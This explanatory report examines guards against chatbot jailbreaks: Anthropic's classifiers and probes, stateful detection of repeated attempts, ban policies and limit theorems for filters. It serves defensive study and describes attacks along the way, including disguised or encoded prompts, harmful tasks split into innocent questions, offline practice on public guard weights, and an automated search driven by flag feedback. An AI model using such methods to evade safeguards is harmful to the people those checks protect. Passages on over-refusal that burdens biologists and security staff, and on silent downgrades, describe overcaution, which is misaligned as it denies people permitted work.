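An attacker writes the question but can only influence the chatbot's answer, so the answer gives a guard evidence that is harder to fake. Anthropic has checked answers since its first Constitutional Classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). One classifier checked the question, and another scored the answer after every token and stopped it if the score passed a threshold. Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained both on examples that a language model generated from a constitution, a list of rules describing which content is permitted and which is restricted.

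Sharma and colleagues tried to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a field. They invited 405 people to attack an early version of their guard. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A more practical version refused over 95% of the jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%.

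When separate classifiers checked the question and the answer, attackers found ways to get dangerous answers that looked harmless on their own. For example, "Yes, use the second one" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question. This increased compute by 50%, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

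Anthropic's final system, described in January 2026, has two stages. A check that uses very little compute screens every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier instead of refusing it. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing. Anthropic ran the system alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which would be about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals per million exchanges. The review bands described earlier work similarly, but here a model does the reviewing, so 55,000 cases aren't a problem.

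The first stage in Cunningham and colleagues' system takes little compute and looks for signs of a jailbreak. According to them, OpenAI also uses a low-compute first stage, but it checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology.

### Two checks with different mistakes

The first stage is a linear probe on the chatbot model's internal activity. As the model writes each token, it computes thousands of numbers that software normally throws away. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, this takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't count as harm.

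When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines both opinions:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Each z is the log-odds of harm. If the probe gives a probability of 88% and the classifier gives 27%, the combined probability is about 66%. A high probability from the probe can therefore outweigh a low one from the classifier.

Combining a probe with a classifier helps because they tend to miss different attacks. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, 10% get past both when they miss the same ones, but only 1% do when their mistakes are unrelated. On about 7,000 recorded attempts by human attackers, the scores of the probe and the classifier were less similar than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. But those people hadn't designed their attacks to beat this probe, and an attacker who did might find texts that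 beat both.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
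| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in computing overhead is the best-supported result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds about 1% to compute.

The gain in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk weaknesses, so finding only one could be luck. The improvement in refusals also looks smaller in the table than in Anthropic's summary, which compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two middle systems refused less than the final one.

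### What 1,700 hours of testing leaves open

Human attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. They could earn rewards of up to $35,000, and Anthropic gave them sample questions and the marking guides. But Cunningham and colleagues don't report giving them the classifiers' scores or weights. This put the attackers in a much weaker position than Kanwat's search, so the two results don't show which guard is stronger.

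The two-stage system without a probe gives reason for caution. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for it either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The system also has an easier job than most guards because its rules cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask a chatbot about. A guard with Roblox's 25 categories, including dating and donations, would see far more borderline messages, so it would probably flag more than 0.05% of messages. Even within the weapons rules, the probe alone flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, which would affect chemists and biologists most.

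Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. That may be true, but no informed attacker has publicly tested it on this system. Lee and colleagues' guard LADE also uses signals from the chatbot's own model, and an attack tailored to it still got most prompts past it. Shire and Kim's results showed that an operator also has to recheck a probe's threshold after every update to the model it monitors.

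Ordinary software bugs can defeat all of these protections. In the 2025 tests, Sharma and colleagues traced one attacker's apparent universal jailbreak to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues found other bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end as well as testing the classifiers.

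## Can defenders spot repeated attempts?

Defenders can often spot repeated attempts if the attacker has to practise on their service. Someone who learns from a guard's decisions usually fails many times before succeeding, and each failure leaves a flag in the operator's records. One flagged message could come from a curious student, but 3,000 from the same account in a day are hard to explain innocently. A guard that judges each message separately can't detect this pattern, so other software or a person has to review the messages together. Such monitoring is much weaker against an attacker who needs only a few attempts, and it can't detect practice on a private copy of the guard.

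### Looking for near-copies

Researchers first tried to spot repeated attempts in attacks on image classifiers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries to catch someone who is still building an attack. Such a defence is stateful, meaning that its response to a query depends on earlier ones. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), these defences usually compare each new query with the stored ones and, if it is too similar to any of them, reject it or ban the account. One such defence, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

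For chatbots, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) similarly recommends checking for near-duplicates of refused prompts, which it treats as a strong sign of repeated jailbreak attempts.

But Chen and colleagues also devised attacks that get around this kind of defence. In tests for *Blacklight* (2020), Chen and colleagues' scheme caught only a small share of an attack's queries, which left it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar to one another. This probably happens often on chatbots, because people tend to reword an innocent question and ask again when the chatbot refuses it.

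### Hundreds of thousands of queries

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute used to beat two leading deployed classifier systems, Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's for GPT-5. The attack's only feedback was whether the classifiers flagged each message. It took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's, on accounts exempt from bans.

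The approach still worked a few months later. In the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the method got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the company's classifiers on three models, two of them newer than Sonnet 4.5.

Davies and colleagues think that checks on single messages probably can't fully prevent such attacks. They recommend adding batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests. The queries cost only $330 and $210, which would deter few attackers, but they produced many flags. Davies and colleagues expect that those flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. The result therefore shows that the classifiers can be beaten, but it doesn't show that an ordinary customer could have beaten them unnoticed. The research also took months. Before publication, both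 companies had reproduced the attack and were working on countermeasures.

Davies and colleagues don't report how many of the attack's 660,000 queries were flagged. At the 0.05% rate that Anthropic measured on real traffic, 660,000 ordinary messages would produce about 330 flags. If the classifiers flagged even a tenth of the attack's queries, the total would be 66,000.

### Five flags in a thousand messages

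Most decisions about suspicious accounts are harder than that. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 1,000 messages expects 0.5 flags. If flags were independent, meaning that one flag made another no more likely, the chance of getting exactly k of them would be about:

P(k) = e^(−0.5) × 0.5ᵏ / k!

| Flags in 1,000 messages | Share of ordinary users |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% |
| 1 | 30.3% |
| 2 | 7.6% |
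| 3 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% |
| 5 or more | 0.017% |

About 1 user in 5,800 would get five or more flags by chance. In a service with a million such users, suspending everyone with at least five flags would wrongly suspend about 170 people.

In real traffic, flags aren't independent, because people keep asking about the same things. A biologist who works on viruses may send dozens of similar questions a week, and a classifier that wrongly flags one of them will probably wrongly flag others.

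Suppose 1% of the million users are biologists, who have 1% of their messages flagged, while everyone else has 0.04% flagged. The average flag rate is still 0.05%. But each biologist now gets an average of ten flags in 1,000 messages, and 97% of them get at least five. The rule would suspend about 9,700 biologists and 60 other innocent people, more than 50 times as many as in the first calculation. If the service also had 20 real attackers and the rule caught them all, only about 1 in 500 suspended accounts would belong to an attacker.

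These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. In a fallback, a flag triggers a switch to a less capable model. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement on everyday health and educational questions. On OpenAI's forum, in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a diabetes researcher complained of extra checks on every turn of every conversation. That is only one person's account, but clustered flags would look like this to a user.

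Security professionals have a similar problem. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 to miss fewer dangerous ones. This may be sensible for any single request, but it means a company's security team can be flagged repeatedly just for doing its job.

An operator could raise the limit to 50 flags in 1,000 messages. The biologists in the example would almost never reach it, while a long automated search probably would. But a search of at most eight queries, like those Li and colleagues ran against Jev, would stay well below it. An operator could also compare biologists with other biologists, if it knew which users were biologists.

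### Harm spread over many messages

Counting flags doesn't help when every message looks harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Llama Guard 3 could barely tell these questions from genuinely harmless ones. The area under its ROC curve was 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Training it on examples of the same kind raised the area to 0.76.

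Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of individual messages. They selected up to 30 of the most suspicious messages from each user's history and gave them to a model together. This raised the area under the curve from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama Guard 3, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the model can reason about a collection of messages.

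False alarms still rose sharply when harmful users also sent many ordinary messages, as they probably do in practice. The method also assumes the company can trace every message to the right person.

### Limits, bans and identity checks

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time, which mainly gives the company time to notice repeated attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute. At that rate, 660,000 queries would take about nine days on one account, but less than a day on ten.

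Each company sets its own rules for responding to repeated attempts. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a business that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 first gets an error and a warning email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access. Developers can attach an identifier to each user so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole business. OpenAI recommends this but doesn't require it, and asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

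OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes similar rules for its cybersecurity models. OpenAI may suspend access once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, though it suspends an individual user only after human review and warnings. It says it may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and customers can appeal.

Defenders can also respond with extra checks, which slow answers but are a much smaller penalty than a ban for an account that may belong to a biologist. In June 2026, OpenAI told users that many risky requests could trigger extra checks on everything an account sent, even on unrelated subjects. By late July, its help page no longer mentioned this trigger, but OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* still told users that a check doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule.

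Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, according to company figures quoted by the campaign site No AI Lockout. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and 1,700 succeeded. The bans cover every kind of violation, not just repeated flags. The appeals don't show how many users were wrongly banned, because fewer than 4% appealed and some innocent people may not have bothered.

Bans work better when a new account is hard to get. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks for a few uses, partly to prevent abuse. The checks require a government ID and a selfie. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that they cover consumer accounts but not customers who reach Claude through the API, the interface for software. That is a large gap, since an automated attacker would probably prefer the API. OpenAI's *Why am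 I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company also asks some users for a government ID.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest a way to measure how much bans slow an attacker down. Testers attack a system that never bans them but records each time it would have. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the company adds that time to the tester's total for each recorded ban. If a tester succeeds after 40 hours with 30 recorded bans, and each new account takes two hours, the attack would take 100 hours. This would be a useful addition to tests like the UK institute's, which measured the classifiers without the bans.

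### Keeping the records

A company can only compare requests if it keeps them, and some business customers require it not to. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for most customers whose data it previously didn't retain. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the reason: "Some attacks only become visible across multiple requests." By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in cases such as an automated flag, and a log records each access.

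Some customers objected. The Stack reported that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a system that lets businesses store the records in their own cloud accounts, as long as Anthropic's software can still monitor them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention until the new system was available to them. Until then, Anthropic would presumably have little history to compare for those customers.

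### Telling the attacker less

A company can also make its refusals less informative, for example by giving no reason. But the UK institute's attack needed only to know whether a message was flagged, and a company could withhold that only by hiding the block itself. Li and colleagues' small searches also did no better with scores than without them.

Anthropic tried something close to this in June 2026, though to restrict AI development rather than to stop jailbreaks. Fable 5 silently passed some requests about building advanced AI to a weaker model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible after researchers complained. Anthropic now also gives API customers a reason when it refuses such a request. Silent downgrades may confuse an attacker, but honest users can't appeal against a block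 they don't know about, and may unknowingly rely on a worse answer.

### Practice that leaves no trace

All of these measures depend on the attacker practising where someone can see the attempts.

| Where the attacker practises | Who could notice |
|---|---|
| On the target product | The product's operator |
| On the attacker's own account with the guard's vendor | The vendor, but not the operator |
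| On a downloaded copy of the guard | Nobody |

Jev is an example of the middle case. TypeSafe could look for customers who send thousands of near-identical harmful texts, although researchers testing the guard would send much the same thing.

Defenders may see no repeated attempts when the guard's weights are public, as with Llama Guard and Shieldstral. An attacker can test texts on a copy of the guard offline, with no rate limit and no account to lose. The first message that reaches the real product may then be an attack the guard doesn't flag.

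An operator can make an attacker's offline practice less reliable by training its own copy of the guard further. The attacker would then have to check the attack on the live service, where the guard flags failed attempts. This may not help much if the two versions remain similar, since Azizi and colleagues found that weaknesses in one typed judge carried over fully to a closely related one.

Operators can also look for patterns in the messages that the guard passed. If the same unusual text suddenly arrives from hundreds of accounts, someone has probably shared an attack. Spotting this could limit how far the attack spreads, but it wouldn't catch the person who used it first.

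## Do mathematical results rule out a guard that always holds?

Mathematical proofs show that some guards can't hold against every attack, however well their designers train them. The best-known proof covers guards with much less computing power than the model they protect. But it uses a model specially constructed to allow such an attack, so it doesn't show that anyone can beat the guard on a particular product.

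### The theorem

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any large, varied source of harmless prompts, someone could build a language model and write harmful prompts for it that no filter much weaker than the model can tell from the harmless ones.

The theorem depends on three terms:

- **Filter:** a program that reads a prompt and passes or rejects it. Its developers can query the model while training it, but the filter can't see the model's weights or internal activity. Llama Guard is a filter in this sense.
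- **Computing budget:** the number of steps a program can take one after another. If the model takes about t steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and t were a million, t^ε would be 1,000.
- **Indistinguishable:** the filter flags both kinds of prompt at almost the same rate.

The difference d − f, a filter's detection rate minus its false-positive rate, measures how well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. For Jev, the difference was 52 percentage points in Li and colleagues' test without an attack. Under the theorem, it is close to zero, and changing the threshold moves both rates together. A filter that flags 1% of the harmless prompts then catches only about 1% of the harmful ones, and to catch 90% of the harmful prompts, it would have to flag about 90% of the harmless ones.

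### A puzzle that takes time

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996 as a way to send messages that can't be read until later. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a long series of steps, and extra processors don't speed this up because each step needs the result of the one before.

To make one, a person multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n and picks a starting number r. The solver has to square r a total of t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n:

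solution = r^(2^t) mod n

With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. 77 is easy to factor, but nobody is known to be able to factor a well-chosen number with many hundreds of digits on an ordinary computer. Solving a puzzle that uses such a number might take billions of squarings, while its maker, who knows the factors, needs only a few thousand multiplications.

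In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution. The encrypted request looks random, so a program that writes ordinary prompts can use it in place of its random choices, and the finished prompt reads like any other. The model that Ball and colleagues construct can recover the hidden request and answer it. A weak filter would run out of time before it could detect that a request was hidden. On nearly all ordinary prompts, the constructed model behaves just like the model it was built from.

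Ball and colleagues assume, as cryptographers have for decades, that there is no faster way to do the squaring, but nobody has proved this. A large enough quantum computer could factor n and take the shortcut. Newer puzzles might resist quantum computers, but whether the proof can be extended to them is an open question.

### Knowing the guard makes no difference

The attacker in this theorem doesn't have to study the guard. The model and the method of writing prompts are fixed before the filter is chosen, and the same method works against every filter that is weak enough. Knowing the filter's categories, output format and threshold therefore gives the attacker no advantage, and the operator gains nothing by hiding or changing them.

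Most of the attacks in earlier sections exploited mistakes that a better-trained guard might not make. Kanwat's imitations, for example, mostly stopped working after retraining. In the theorem, the filter fails because it can't do the necessary calculation in time, which training can't fix.

### How far the theorem reaches

Greg Gluch, one of the paper's authors, taught the result at MIT in April 2026. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), the notes from that class, points out that the theorem doesn't mean an existing model is open to this attack. Someone would have to replace the model with one that looks for hidden puzzles. The theorem is therefore most relevant to an organisation that has to filter a model it doesn't trust and can't inspect. A company that trained its own model has less reason to expect such a hidden mode.

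Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompts also applies only when the model has far more computing power than the guard. In the example with a million steps, the theorem stops applying once the guard has 1,000 steps, and a guard with a tenth of the model's budget would have 100,000. The theorem therefore doesn't prove their conclusion that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". The proof gives no value of ε for real systems, so nobody can use it to tell whether a guard with 12 billion parameters is too small for a particular chatbot.

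The theorem doesn't rule out a guard as capable as the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, argues that such a guard would defeat its own purpose, because its owner could use it in place of the untrusted model and would also have to make sure the guard itself was safe. That is a reasonable argument about cost and trust, but it isn't part of the proof. Some operators may be willing to pay for such a guard, but computing power alone wouldn't be enough, since Li and colleagues' severity framing got many flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra.

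Nor does the theorem predict how often attacks will succeed or what they will cost. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a simple lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses a system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × L

Here α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and L is the smallest loss such an output causes. If 100 of a million messages come from attackers, one attack succeeds if σ is 1%, and 50 succeed if σ is 50%. Both values are consistent with the theorem, but an operator would treat them very differently, and can only find out by testing which is closer to the guard's actual rate.

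### Can real models do the calculation?

One objection to the theorem is that real chatbots weren't built to solve time-lock puzzles and would probably fail at them. The 2025 version of the paper concedes that the constructed model may behave in a "contrived" way, but answers that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. Its example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts as software, in which thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a weakness that had seemed to be a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show how likely a time-lock attack is, because theoretical flaws that never caused trouble don't become well known.

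Ball and colleagues also offer experimental evidence, using disguises much simpler than time-lock puzzles. They gave two guards 1,097 jailbreak prompts, first as written and then in several disguised forms that a reader would have to decode.

| Guard | Passed as written | Passed in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 34% | 66% to 88% |
| ShieldGemma | 79% | 78% to 92% |

These figures include prompts that the guards missed even without a disguise, so they aren't bypass rates. Still, the disguises clearly made a large difference for Llama Guard 2. The team also tried 60 disguised prompts on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and described two successes but gave no overall rate.

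Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that a related attack got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok because their filters couldn't decode the requests. Ball and colleagues describe the same work as defeating safety training inside the models. Either way, commercial models can sometimes decode a request that their safeguards fail to recognise. The theorem also requires the harmful prompts to look just like harmless ones, which is a much stronger condition.

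Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a limit more directly by giving filters more and more computing power. The rate of harmful outputs fell but levelled off above zero for every model and filter they tested. This is weak evidence for a fundamental limit, because they identified harmful outputs partly by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs may have been harmless, and a better filter might have caught the rest.

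### Refusing strange prompts

An operator could refuse prompts that look like code or random characters. This should stop many of the disguises in the experiments, though it would cause some false alarms for programmers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends teaching filters to read common encodings, which would probably cause fewer false alarms.

Neither measure works against the prompts in the theorem, because those prompts look ordinary. But the proof requires harmless prompts to vary enough to encode a puzzle. If n has 2,048 bits, a common size in cryptography, n and r together are about 4,000 bits long. If each word of a prompt could carry five bits, the attacker would need at least 800 words. A puzzle of that size can't fit in a product that accepts only short messages, and if users can only pick from a thousand fixed questions, each choice carries about ten bits.

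Marinov and Fitzgerald also describe a more hopeful result, which Goldwasser and three other colleagues proved in 2020 for classifiers that may answer "I don't know". The defender looks for two rules that fit all the training examples but disagree about the new input, and the classifier declines to answer if such a pair exists. With enough training examples, the classifier rarely declines on ordinary inputs, and on hostile ones it nearly always either answers correctly or declines.

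The 2020 result is consistent with the later theorem because it assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known family of rules that the defender can learn and apply. To apply the correct rule to a locked prompt, a filter would have to solve the puzzle, which it doesn't have time to do.

### Reading the answer as well

The constructed model answers the hidden request in plain language, so a filter on answers could catch the result even if a filter on prompts misses the request. Anthropic's exchange classifier is meant to do this by reading the prompt and answer together.

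Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about a filter that sees both the prompt and the answer. It is stronger in one way, because it covers filters with more computing power than the model. But it requires a different constructed model, which hides harm inside answers that look harmless, and the harm must take more computing power to recognise than the filter has. Their example of such harm is a long business plan that saves money by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

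The paper's two further results both require the model to share a key with the attacker or publish a key. In the table, "any efficient filter" means any filter whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

| What the filter does | Which filters fail | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | Those much weaker than the model | Solve hidden puzzles |
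| Checks prompts | Any efficient filter | Use a key to read hidden requests |
| Checks prompts and answers | Any efficient filter | Hide harm in its answers |
| Rewrites prompts | Any efficient filter | Share a secret key with the attacker |

The result on rewriting also assumes a hidden watermark that survives the filter's edits.

The theorem on answers is much less of a threat to a guard that looks for weapons instructions in plain English. The team write that filters on answers are "trivial to construct" if harm is easy to recognise, but that is too optimistic about today's guards. When jailbreak prompts got past ShieldGemma in the team's own experiments, it also passed 83% to 90% of the answers. Some of those answers may have been harmless, but the models had been trained to comply with harmful requests, and nobody had hidden anything in the answers. Ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger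 problem for these guards than the theorem.

The theorems cover only filters that can't see inside the model, so another way around them is to use a filter that can. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about safety tests. When testers can probe the model's internal activity, the tests are limited by the probe's accuracy, measured by the same d − f that is close to zero for a weak filter in the theorem. A probe could do better than such a filter because the model has already done the compute-heavy calculation, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

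### Policies that no program can apply perfectly

Amer and colleagues study a different limit, which doesn't depend on computing power. They ask when a guard could block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If a model can produce any text of any length, such a guard exists only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether a text breaks it.

A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can search for them, but a ban on computer programs that would ever take a harmful action is not. Someone could write a program that runs a long calculation and deletes a company's files only if the calculation finishes. To judge that program, the guard would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Any guard for a ban on harmful programs makes infinitely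 many mistakes.

A guard that can make infinitely many mistakes may still rarely make one in practice. Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one. Real chatbots also have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, if only as an enormous list. It may be impossible to build, and Ball and colleagues show that a fast enough version may not exist.

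The policy about harmful programs becomes easy to enforce if software monitors the program as it runs instead of checking its text in advance. If the operator can list the harmful actions, and the software can detect and stop every action, it can block exactly those on the list. For example, an operator worried about an AI agent deleting files could put a check on the delete command, and the check would work however the attacker worded the request.
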